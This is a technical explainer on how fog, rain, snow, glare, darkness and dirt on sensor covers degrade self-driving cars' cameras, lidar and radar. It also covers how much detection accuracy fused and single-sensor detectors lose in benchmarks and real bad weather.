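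Lilja and colleagues found that networks can memorize places in their training data, so a network that trains on many drives through a small area can learn its layout even if nobody draws a map. Tesla's service is therefore reasonable evidence that a driverless car can manage without a conventional HD map on low-speed routes, but weak evidence that it could handle a road its software had never encountered. The failure rate of unsupervised cars on their first trips through a city absent from their training data would be better evidence, but no company appears to have published one.

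## How do fog, rain, snow, glare and dirt degrade cameras, lidar and radar?

A car without an HD map depends on its sensors to find the lane, but bad weather can weaken the sensors' signals in the air, coat their covers, or hide the road. Fog tends to affect cameras and lidar together because both use light. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves and pass through fog almost unaffected, but a film of water on the radar's cover can block them.

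### Fog in a camera image

Fog consists of water droplets, most of them a few thousandths of a millimetre across. They scatter some of the light from a van away from the camera, and they scatter daylight into it, which lays a grey veil over the image. Both effects grow with distance. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard formula to add fog to simulated driving scenes. The brightness of each point in the image becomes

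J e^(−σR) + A (1 − e^(−σR))

where J is the point's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and R is the distance. Here σ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light. If a dark van stands in front of a pale wall, the fog adds nearly the same veil to both, so the contrast between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−σR).

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Because e⁻³ is about 5%, the extinction coefficient σ is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 50 metres, σ is about 0.06 per metre.

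Lidar light crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its signal falls as e^(−2σR). At 50 metres, the camera keeps about 5% of the contrast, and the lidar signal drops to about 0.25% of its clear-air strength.

| Distance, with 50 m visibility | Camera contrast left | Lidar signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

At short range, a lidar has plenty of signal to spare, so it can lose most of it and still work. These percentages therefore don't mean that lidar is twenty times worse than a camera at 50 metres. The 5% contrast threshold is based on human eyesight. Software can stretch fainter contrast, but this also amplifies the noise in the image.

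### Glare, darkness and drops on the window

Each camera pixel can register only so much light. When a low sun saturates a pixel, it turns white, and software can't recover the lost detail. A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas but leaves the shadows nearly black. Combining short and long exposures helps, though stray sunlight inside the lens can still wash out the area around the sun.

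At night, cameras receive too little light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one image to the next. This variation is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100, which can hide a pedestrian in dark clothes. A longer exposure collects more photons, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves one metre in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects.

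Rain affects a camera mainly by leaving drops on the window in front of it, according to *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026). The UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed cameras, lidars and radars at targets up to 250 metres away in a field at Cardington, and collected data from January 2022 to March 2024. The researchers have so far published a detailed analysis of only a few days of that data.

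On one of those days, 20 October 2022, a downpour that peaked at 112 millimetres an hour eased to less than 7 millimetres an hour. The camera's image of a high-contrast edge then stayed sharp for about half an hour, until drops formed on the window. After that, the image was at times less sharp than it had been in the much heavier rain. This comparison excludes the heaviest rain, when darkness hid the target. But the researchers also left out images in which drops hid the target completely, so their sharpness scores understate the problem.

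### How far lidar reaches in fog

The strength of a lidar echo depends on the object as well as the fog. Leaving out constants that describe the lidar itself, the power it receives is

ρ e^(−2σR) / R²

where ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects. The R² appears because the reflected light spreads out on its way back.

The lidar that Smith and colleagues analysed can detect a surface reflecting 10% of the light from 220 metres away in clear air. When visibility is 50 metres, the calculated limit for the same surface is about 32 metres. A road sign reflecting a hundred times as much light back to the lidar would be detectable only out to about 60 metres. Making the laser a hundred times more powerful would increase the range by the same amount, but eye-safety limits rule that out.

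The formula agrees well with an early experiment. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four Velodyne and Ibeo lidars in a 30-metre fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. A person carried reflective panels away from the lidars until the lidars stopped detecting them. When visibility was below 40 metres, none of the lidars could detect a panel 25 metres away, even one that reflected 90% of the light. For the two Velodyne models, which had a range of 120 metres for bright surfaces in clear air, the formula predicts a range of about 22 metres in such fog. Adjusting the lidars' settings and using more than one echo per pulse increased the range by only a few metres.

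### False echoes from fog

Droplets close to the lidar also reflect some of its light, and their echo can be stronger than the echo from a real object further away. Li, Duthon and colleagues studied this in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), using the same chamber and a later Velodyne model. They thickened the fog until visibility was 10 metres, then let it clear while the lidar measured the distance to various objects. At first its readings were far too short because it was detecting the fog instead of the objects.

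A dark panel stood 15 metres from the lidar and reflected 5% of the light. One of the lidar's beams gave the right distance to it only once visibility had reached 77 metres. In thicker fog, the fog's echo was probably stronger than the panel's, and Li and colleagues had set the lidar to report only the strongest echo of each pulse. Loss of light can't easily explain the errors, because when visibility is 77 metres the panel's echo keeps about 31% of its strength, and the formula suggests that it would still be about three times as strong as the lidar needed. Reporting several echoes per pulse would help in such cases if the software can tell which one came from the object.

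Bright objects did much better. The lidar fully detected two traffic signs at 15 metres when visibility was only 15 metres. Even with 40 metres of visibility, it barely detected the dark lower part of a dummy 15 metres away. It also picked up a car's number plate before its tyres and windows. A lidar that still detects signs and number plates in fog can therefore appear to work well while missing a person in dark trousers.

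Results from real roads vary for the same reason. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) fitted the roof of a car with two lidars of the model that Li and colleagues had tested, then drove it towards a stationary car on a track in heavy fog. The software first detected the stationary car at distances of 27 to 47 metres. On one recorded drive, the official visibility was 20 to 35 metres. Yet *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites a test in which a lidar returned no points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. Number plates and rear reflectors may have made Lee's target easier to detect, so a figure for a lidar's range in fog is hard to interpret without a description of the target.

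### Would a different kind of lidar help?

Most of these lidars use a wavelength of about 905 nanometres. Bijelic and colleagues suggested adapting military and airborne lidars that use longer wavelengths, such as 1,550 nanometres, but later evidence is mixed. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites measurements in which a 905-nanometre device reached up to 60% further in fog than a 1,550-nanometre one. Both wavelengths are shorter than the diameter of most fog droplets, so the droplets scatter both strongly.

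Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar is a more promising answer to glare. It sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with a copy of that beam, which lets it reject sunlight and light from other lidars. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset of drives with FMCW lidars from the company Aeva, includes scenes in which the sun dazzles the camera but the lidar still measures distance and speed accurately. *AevaScenes* also reports that fog degrades the lidar only minimally.

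The claim about fog needs more support, because rejecting stray light doesn't restore the light that fog has scattered. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) notes that standard near-infrared FMCW lidar suffers severe losses in fog. In a laboratory test in dense fog, noise completely obscured the near-infrared image, while a lidar using longer mid-infrared waves still measured the shape of a steel target. The target was only 1.62 metres away, so the test is far from showing that such a lidar could guide a car through fog.

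Gated cameras can also reduce the haze that fog adds to an image. They send out a flash and open the shutter a moment later, after the light from nearby droplets has come back. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared a gated camera with a standard stereo camera in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber. Bijelic and colleagues describe gated cameras as better than lidar in bad weather but less accurate at measuring distance.

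### Rain, spray and falling snow

Rain usually blocks less light than fog because its drops are much larger. A raindrop 1 millimetre across holds as much water as a million droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across, but the droplets together block about 100 times as much light.

According to *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, rain of 45 millimetres an hour shortened the distance at which a lidar could recognize objects by about 30% and cut the number of valid points by 45%. Another review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports that light rain of 2 millimetres an hour can reduce a lidar's range from 2 kilometres to 1.2, but car lidars work over a few hundred metres at most, and light rain removes far less of the signal over that distance.

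At Cardington, the lidar's echo from a bright target weakened during the downpour and later recovered. In the lighter rain that followed, Smith and colleagues found no clear link between the echo's strength and the rainfall rate. The number of lidar points on the target increased in the rain, possibly because its wet surface scattered more light back.

Water can also make surfaces harder for lidar to detect. A thin film of water darkens most materials, as Li and colleagues point out, so a wet coat reflects less laser light than a dry one. Standing water and glass can return no usable echo, according to *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a 2026 review. A puddle acts like a mirror and reflects the beam away from the car, which can leave a hole in the lidar's picture of the road.

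Tyre spray behaves like a patch of dense fog that travels with the vehicle. A lidar may register the spray as a solid object or miss the vehicle inside it. The Cardington results don't cover spray, because the sensors stood still in a field with no traffic. The site also had very little snow.

Falling snow hides distant objects from cameras and causes false lidar echoes, which often appear as isolated points in the air. Software can delete points that have no neighbours, but a small or dark distant object may also return only a few points. A filter strong enough to remove all the snow could remove that object too.

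### Radar in fog and rain

Car radar works at about 77 gigahertz, with waves 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are at least a hundred times smaller, so they barely disturb the waves. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their simulated scenes unchanged, even in the densest fog.

The Cardington measurements suggest that radar can still get worse during fog. On the morning of 18 March 2022, visibility was low from about 3 a.m. and stayed low, but the radar signal kept falling for hours. If the fog in the air had been the main cause, the signal should have dropped with visibility and then levelled off. Smith and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to water collecting on the radar and its targets. The signal from one target, 175 metres away, was still weak after the fog had cleared.

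Raindrops absorb and scatter much more of the radar signal because they are close to its wavelength in size. At the peak of the Cardington downpour, when some hail was also falling, the echo from the target at 175 metres fell by 20 decibels (dB), to a hundredth of its normal power, and the radar could barely detect it.

Over the whole day, the echo from that target weakened by about 0.16 dB for each millimetre per hour of rain. Ordinary rain of 4 millimetres per hour therefore reduced the echo's power by only about 0.6 dB, or 13%, while 20 millimetres per hour reduced it by about half. The straight-line fit was least reliable in the heaviest rain. The targets were metal reflectors designed to give a strong echo, and a pedestrian gives a much weaker one.

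These power losses shorten radar's range less than their size suggests. Radar waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Halving the power therefore shortens the range by only about 16%. Heavy rain can also return its own echoes, and this clutter is worst at short range, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*.

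### Why radar can't simply take over

Radar produces a coarse picture. The smallest angle it can separate is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With 4-millimetre waves and a 10-centimetre-wide antenna, a radar can separate two objects 100 metres away by direction alone only if they are at least about 4 metres apart, which is more than the width of a lane. At that distance, each pixel of the camera at Cardington covers about 1.2 centimetres.

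Radar can use differences in speed to separate a moving car from its surroundings, but not a stationary hazard. A broken-down lorry, a guardrail and an overhead sign all appear to approach at the self-driving car's own speed. A radar that doesn't measure height can't distinguish the lorry's echo from that of a sign above it. Software that ignores such echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges may therefore hit the lorry.

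Newer imaging radars, often called 4D radars, measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. They still pick up strong clutter from the road surface, guardrails and nearby vehicles, according to *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026). They also produce ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. If the signal bounces off a guardrail on its way to or from a van, it travels further than the direct signal, and the radar may show a second van on the far side of the rail.

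Radar also measures only how fast an object moves towards or away from it, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road ahead can appear to be standing still. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* addresses this with two radars some distance apart on the car. Each measures speed along a slightly different line, and software combines the two measurements to work out the pedestrian's true speed and direction.

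*4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on imaging radar and describes the technology as robust in rain, snow and fog. Much of that research relies on recordings of drives in bad weather. Smith and colleagues object that several well-known radar datasets of such drives, including one from an imaging radar, lack accurate weather measurements. Rain that a driver calls "heavy" could be falling at 10 millimetres an hour or 100, and the Cardington results show how much that difference matters. Smith and colleagues' own published results come from an ordinary radar, so they don't settle how well imaging radar works in bad weather either.

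### Water, mud and ice on the cover

Every sensor sits behind a lens, window or plastic cover. Dirt, mud or ice on a lidar's window blocks the light, and a blob of mud on a camera's lens can hide a whole vehicle. Radar can work through an opaque plastic cover and some kinds of dirt.

How well radar works through dirt depends mostly on how wet the dirt is. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) spread water, standard test dust and mud on a plastic plate and measured how much of a radar signal passed through. The signal crosses a radar's cover twice, so a loss of 6 dB each way halves the radar's range. The last column shows the effect on range for their other results, calculated the same way.

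| On the plate | Greatest loss each way | Range left if the whole cover were like this |
|---|---|---|
| Dry dust | 3 dB | 71% |
| Wet mud made with fine dust | 13 dB | 22% |
| The same mud after drying | 3 dB | 71% |
| Wet mud made with coarse dust | More than 20 dB | Less than 10% |
| Water | More than 20 dB | Less than 10% |

These are worst-case figures from the thickest patches. The plate lay flat, so it held more water and dust than an upright cover on a car would. Even so, the large difference between wet and dry suggests that a radar behind a crust of dried mud could work almost normally on a dry day and then get much worse when rain soaks the mud.

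Cars can clean sensors with wipers and washers, and keep them clear with heaters and water-repellent coatings. Smith and colleagues warn that cleaning can wear down a sensor's surface over time. Washing a radar's cover may also degrade its signal until the water runs off. At Cardington, the camera, lidar and radar all took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, so a car's sensing can still be poor after the weather clears.

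Thin layers of frost or ice on a radar's cover reflect and scatter its signal. Heating the cover is harder for radar than for cameras because a heater that melts the ice quickly needs a lot of metal, which blocks radar waves. *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* describes a heater with a metal pattern designed to let the radar's frequency through.

### Snow on the road

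Snow that covers lane markings hides them from cameras and lidar, even when the sensors are clean and the air is clear. White lines on white snow give a camera no contrast to detect, and the lidar beam stops at the surface of the snow. Radar can't reliably detect ordinary painted lines even on a dry road.

Snow also interferes with localisation. Levinson and Thrun's method relies on differences in the brightness of the ground, which snow hides. Ploughed snow can bury kerbs and form banks that look like kerbs in the wrong place. A car can still find its position from buildings, poles and signs if its map includes them. Even then, staying exactly in the mapped lane may be a mistake, because other drivers often follow the wheel tracks in the snow instead.

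### Losses that several sensors share

An extra sensor helps most when it keeps working in conditions where the others fail. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates cameras as poor in both rain and fog, lidar as medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar as high in both. These ratings fairly summarise the effects of water in the air, at least in ordinary rain, but they leave out what builds up on the sensors' covers. Slush or wet mud from a lorry ahead can coat all three sensors at once.

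Few researchers have studied such combinations. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that most had studied one type of sensor or one type of fault at a time. They have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, each at four levels of severity, so that others can test faults together. The results will depend on how realistic the simulated faults are.

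| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensors with a serious loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak signal, false echoes nearby | Little loss in the air, but water can collect on the cover | Camera and lidar |
| Very heavy rain | Less contrast, drops on the window | Shorter range | Weaker signal, clutter nearby | All three |
| Falling snow | Hides distant objects | False echoes, shorter range | Little loss if the snow is dry | Camera and lidar |
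| Snow on the road | Can't detect lane lines | Can't detect lane lines or buried kerbs | Can't detect lane lines in any weather | All three, for lane lines |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels | Some extra noise, less with FMCW | None | Mainly camera |
| Darkness | Noise and blur | None | None | Camera |
| Dry dirt on the cover | Blocked or blurred | Blocked | Small loss | Camera and lidar |
| Water or wet mud on the cover | Blocked or blurred | Blocked or weakened | Large loss | All three |
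| Frost or ice on the cover | Blocked or blurred | Blocked | Reflected and scattered signal | All three |
| Guardrails and other metal nearby | None | Few problems | Ghosts and clutter | Radar |

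## How much accuracy is lost when sensors degrade, and do extra kinds of sensor help?

Researchers measure how much accuracy a self-driving car loses by running perception software on degraded data and counting its mistakes. Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the degradation, so fog that removes 95% of an image's contrast doesn't make the software miss 95% of the cars. Some detectors need only a small part of the signal, while others fail after changes a person would hardly notice.

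### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers typically train a detector on data from clear weather and test it on both clear and degraded data. Some use real drives in fog or snow for the degraded data. Others alter clear recordings, for example by adding a grey veil to the images or deleting lidar points. This is cheaper and keeps every car and pedestrian in the same place for both tests.

Object detection is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which researchers also use for online maps. The software draws a box around each object, and the box counts as correct if it is close enough to the true one. How close it must be depends on the benchmark. For cars in KITTI, a set of drives recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, the volume that the two boxes share must be at least 70% of the volume they cover together. For a car 1.8 metres wide, an otherwise perfect box fails if it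 is more than 32 centimetres too far to one side. Tests on K-Radar, a set that includes real fog, rain and snow, often require only 50%, so the same box could be up to 60 centimetres off.

### Twenty-seven kinds of damage

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) simulated 27 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data, each at five strengths. Four were types of weather, and the others included sensor noise, missing lidar points, motion blur, distorted objects and poor alignment between camera and lidar. The researchers tested 24 detectors on altered versions of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset. These are the nuScenes scores of the best detector of each type.

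| Test data | Cameras only (BEVFormer) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Part of the lidar's view blocked | Not tested | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Errors in correcting for the car's motion | Not tested | 11.0 | 27.6 |

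In simulated snow, the camera-only detector lost 86% of its score, while the detector that used both cameras and lidar lost 8%. Dong and colleagues concluded that reliable detection requires either lidar or much more robust camera-only models.

On KITTI, however, a detector with an extra sensor did much worse in simulated snow than one that used only lidar. Snow reduced the score of the lidar-only detector, PV-RCNN, from 84.4 to 52.4. It reduced the score of Focals Conv, which uses lidar and a camera, from 85.9 to 34.8, having damaged the data from both sensors. Dong and colleagues think detectors lost less accuracy on nuScenes because its training drives include some rain.

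The two detectors in the table that use lidar lose the most accuracy from errors in correcting for the car's movement, rather than from weather. The nuScenes lidar makes 20 sweeps a second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre during each sweep, and software has to shift the points to compensate. When the researchers added small errors to this correction, CenterPoint lost more than 80% of its score. They also tried several standard ways of varying the training data to make detectors more robust, but these hardly helped.

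### Real fog and snow

Data from real bad weather is scarce. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) report in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* that thick fog occurs during only about 0.01% of driving in North America. They recorded 10,000 kilometres of driving through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, trained detectors on the clear-weather recordings, and tested how well the detectors found cars in the rest. They defined dense fog as visibility below 100 metres. The table gives scores for cars rated moderately difficult to detect.

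| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, combined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All sensors, weighted by detail | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The camera scored slightly higher in dense fog than in clear weather, while the lidar lost more than half its score. This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, whose camera-only detectors were the fragile ones. One reason for the difference is that the detectors here drew flat boxes on the camera's view, so they didn't have to estimate each car's distance, which is what cameras do worst. Another is that the foggy scenes were easier. Bijelic and colleagues note that bad weather can bring fewer vehicles and larger gaps between them, so fewer cars block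 the view of others, and they explain radar's higher score in fog the same way. The easier scenes may therefore have offset some loss in the camera's accuracy.

The fourth row shows sensor fusion failing in dense fog, where a detector with a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera scored nine points lower than one with only an ordinary camera. AVOD, an existing method that combines camera and lidar, scored only 26.3.

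The method in the last row avoids this by estimating how much information each part of each sensor's picture contains. It divides the picture into small patches and calculates the entropy of each one,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the patch's pixels that have a given brightness. If the whole patch is the same grey, as in thick fog, H is 0. If half the pixels are black and half white, H is 1. The network learns to give less weight to patches with low entropy. During training, the researchers also removed sensors at random so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them. The measure is crude, since random noise also raises entropy, but it beat the camera alone in every kind of weather.

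### How a bad sensor spoils a good one

Suppose a self-driving car is 40 metres from a van. Its camera estimates the distance as 44 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and its lidar estimates 40.1 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The standard method for simple sensor fusion weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error. The lidar's estimate therefore counts 1,600 times as much as the camera's, and the combined estimate is 40.1 metres.

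Now suppose the lidar detects fog 5 metres away instead of the van. If the software still assumes a lidar error of 0.1 metres, it puts the van at about 5 metres. If it recognizes that the error could be as much as 40 metres, it puts the van at 43.6 metres, close to the camera's estimate. Combining the two sensors helps only if the software has a realistic estimate of each one's current reliability.

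Neural networks learn from the training data how much weight to give each sensor. BEVFusion converts camera images and lidar points into two top-down grids, stacks them and detects objects in the result. If the lidar always worked during training, little in training would have taught the network to detect objects without it. An empty lidar grid is then unlike the training data (a distribution shift), and it can ruin the whole output even though the camera grid is unchanged.

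In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested the effect of removing one kind of sensor at a time. They report scores on nuScenes, including scores for methods designed to cope with the loss.

| Method | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, sensors removed at random in training | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
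| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Without lidar, ordinary BEVFusion detected essentially nothing, although all six cameras were working. It did worse than a detector designed to use only cameras. Its score also fell sharply, to 20.2, when the lidar covered only the 120 degrees ahead.

### Training for a missing sensor

One remedy is to hide a sensor at random during training. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, the detector received both sensors half the time, only cameras a quarter of the time and only lidar the other quarter. This raised BEVFusion's score without lidar from 0 to 12.1, but lowered its score with both sensors working by nearly 11 points. Few companies would accept that loss, since the sensors work most of the time.

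Grace-BEV, the researchers' own method, performs much better with the same mixture. The researchers first train part of the network to find objects from the cameras alone. A small added component then learns to rely more on that part when the lidar data looks sparse, and finally they train everything together. Without the camera-only stage, the final score without lidar was only 2.1.

Grace-BEV adds only about 3% to the size of the network and 0.05 milliseconds to a processing time of about 41 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. But its score without lidar is almost the same as the 32.6 the researchers got from a detector trained on cameras alone. Good training can recover the accuracy that the remaining sensors allow, which here is about half the score with all sensors working.

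Other methods try to repair the damaged signal. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes one that corrects a degraded sensor's data before it reaches the detector, so the original detector can be used unchanged, without retraining. The method can't recreate the data from a sensor that has failed completely.

Faults in several sensors at once are harder to prepare for. Dong and colleagues found that Focals Conv, which uses both camera and lidar, did worse than lidar-only detectors when they added noise to both inputs. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests combinations of faults, such as missing camera frames together with interference from another lidar.

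### Adding a camera in bad weather

The Grace-BEV tests mostly cover lidar failures. In real rain and snow, the camera is often the problem, because drops or slush cover part of its view. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar with imaging radar. They trained and tested the detectors on K-Radar's recordings of real bad weather, and grouped the results by how much of the camera's image was usable. The scores for one of the detectors, 3D-LRF, were as follows:

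| Sensors and method | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| Camera added, whole network trained together | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| Camera added, with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

With ordinary training, the detector lost about a third of its score when the camera was fully obscured. The other detector, L4DR, fell much less, from 59.0 to 55.6.

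The RAF method estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is and reduces the influence of the worst parts to a fifth. During training, it compares the camera image at each point with the lidar and radar data there. The researchers had labelled each image as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured, so the network could learn how the sensors agree when the camera is working. It then learns to judge reliability from the image alone. With RAF, the camera helped when part of the image was usable and did almost no harm when none of it was.

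The labels were essential. When Park and colleagues trained the network to produce its reliability map using only the final detections as feedback, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. With the labels and some tolerance for small errors in camera alignment, it rose to 82.0.

Adding the camera also slowed 3D-LRF from 9.8 frames a second to 7.0 on a desktop graphics card. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would therefore move 2.9 metres between frames instead of 2.1. Almost all of the slowdown came from processing the camera images, not from RAF.

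In the same tests, adding lidar to CRN, a detector that uses a camera and radar, raised the overall score from 41.5 to 66.4. Bad weather weakens lidar, but adding it still helped in heavy snow, where the score rose by less, from 40.4 to 49.1.

These results suggest that training on real bad weather is worthwhile. However, *AW-MoE* (2026) reports that training a single network on several kinds of weather gave unstable results, because changes that helped in one kind of weather conflicted with changes that helped in another.

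### Is simulated weather a fair test?

Published scores depend heavily on how researchers simulate the weather. Dong and colleagues reported an average of 62.8 for BEVFusion in simulated snow. Zhang and colleagues tested it in five strengths of snow on a benchmark called nuScenes-C, and their scores average about 29, with a score of 0.5 in the heaviest snow. Because of this, *Repair Before You Fuse* uses other researchers' scores only as context and bases its conclusions on its own side-by-side tests.

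A simulator's severity settings are also a poor measure of difficulty. *SenseWeather* (2026) found that image damage increased almost steadily as simulated weather intensified, but did not reliably predict how well the software would perform. It is reasonable to compare two detectors at "severity 3", but that setting may not be equally hard for every task.

Whether simulated results carry over to real weather depends on the kind of weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models that label every part of a camera image. They checked whether the models that did well on artificially damaged images also did well on real ones from similar streets.

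The correlation between scores in simulated and real conditions was 0.87 for snow, where 1 would be perfect. For fog it was only 0.35, so scores in simulated fog explain about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The correlation was lower still, at 0.27, when brightened images were used as a substitute for real night scenes. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the correlation was a fairly strong 0.76.

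This matters for the earlier results because Dong and colleagues altered their camera images with effects from the same family. They report checking that performance was consistent between their simulated weather and real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues studied a different task, so their results don't refute this, but the camera-only fog scores deserve less confidence than the snow scores. Even a perfect correlation would show only that simulated weather ranks models correctly, and the accuracy lost in real weather could still be larger or smaller than in simulation.

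Training detectors on more realistic artificial fog has helped only slightly, if at all. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to clear images from Waymo's dataset according to the distance of each object. When people compared pairs of images, they preferred the new fog to an older method's 93% of the time. The researchers then trained detectors on the artificial fog first and on real fog afterwards. With the usual training settings, these detectors did worse on real fog than ones trained only on real fog. With adjusted settings, they did better by at most 1.2 points out of 100.

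A simulation's assumptions can also determine its results. Panwar and colleagues left radar unchanged in their simulated fog, so any test with their data will show that fog has no effect on radar.

### Why a detection score isn't a crash rate

mAP counts all objects of a class equally, so missing a car parked far down a side street lowers the score as much as missing one stopped directly ahead. The score also covers the whole range of confidence levels at which the software could report an object, whereas the software in a car on the road must run at a single level. A drop in mAP from 68 to 54 therefore doesn't mean that a car will crash a fifth more often.

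The software also gets repeated chances to detect the same object as the car drives. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 30% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But if the detector misses the pedestrian because fog hides dark trousers, it will probably miss in all ten frames. Two detectors with the same score can therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether their errors are scattered or persistent.

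The benchmarks are better suited to comparing designs. If a method scores zero when one sensor fails, its makers should fix that fault, whatever its crash rate would be.

### Should a car rely on cameras alone?

Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", and Waymo's chief executive replied by wishing him luck without it, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Musk has made two main arguments for relying on cameras. One is that extra sensors make a car less safe, because when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, the software can't tell which is right. The other is that people drive using their eyes, so cameras and a network trained on enough driving should be sufficient.

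According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems reach their safety limit well before they are good enough to drive without a driver, and that each kind of sensor adds something the others lack.

The problem in Musk's first argument is real. 3D-LRF's score fell by a third when its camera was blinded, and camera-lidar detectors did worse than lidar-only ones in simulated snow on KITTI. But the camera caused the harm in both cases, and better training removed nearly all of it in the first. BEVFusion, with no special protection, also beat the camera-only detector DETR3D in all 25 weather conditions that Zhang and colleagues simulated. But it did worse than DETR3D when the lidar failed outright or covered only the 120 degrees ahead. DETR3D is an old design, and newer camera-only detectors would narrow BEVFusion's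 lead in simulated weather.

Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it shows that at least one is wrong. Without lidar to compare against, the cameras' estimate may still be wrong, but the car has lost one way to detect the error.

The second argument is harder to test because academic benchmarks are so small. nuScenes contains less than six hours of driving, while Tesla can collect data from millions of customers' cars. A network trained on far more examples could learn to judge distance better and use fainter contrast. The camera performed strongly in real fog in Bijelic and colleagues' tests, which gives Tesla's argument some support, at least for detecting that a car is there. But more data can't recover detail lost to saturated pixels or a muddy lens, and NHTSA is still investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust.

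The evidence for Waymo's argument is strongest when only one kind of sensor is degraded. In the darkest night scenes that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the camera-only detector scored 2.0, the lidar-only detector 56.3, and BEVFusion, which combines the two sensors, 62.1. BEVFusion also did much better than either sensor alone in the thickest simulated fog, which weakened both. It scored 50.0, against 17.1 for the camera and 34.7 for lidar. In the heaviest snow, all three detectors scored less than 2.

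A weakness that two kinds of sensor share can cause many of their joint misses, even if it rarely arises. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss 5% of objects in clear air, independently, so that both miss 0.25%. Suppose also that 1% of driving takes place in fog, where each misses half the objects, still independently. Both then miss a quarter of the objects in fog, and about half of all joint misses happen in that 1% of driving. This is the main argument for adding radar, which fog barely affects.

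Yet public tests rarely include radar. Zhang and colleagues' detectors use only cameras and lidar, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), another study of missing sensors, discards the radar data that nuScenes provides. Park and colleagues do include radar, but they measure how well the software finds ordinary cars, not pedestrians.

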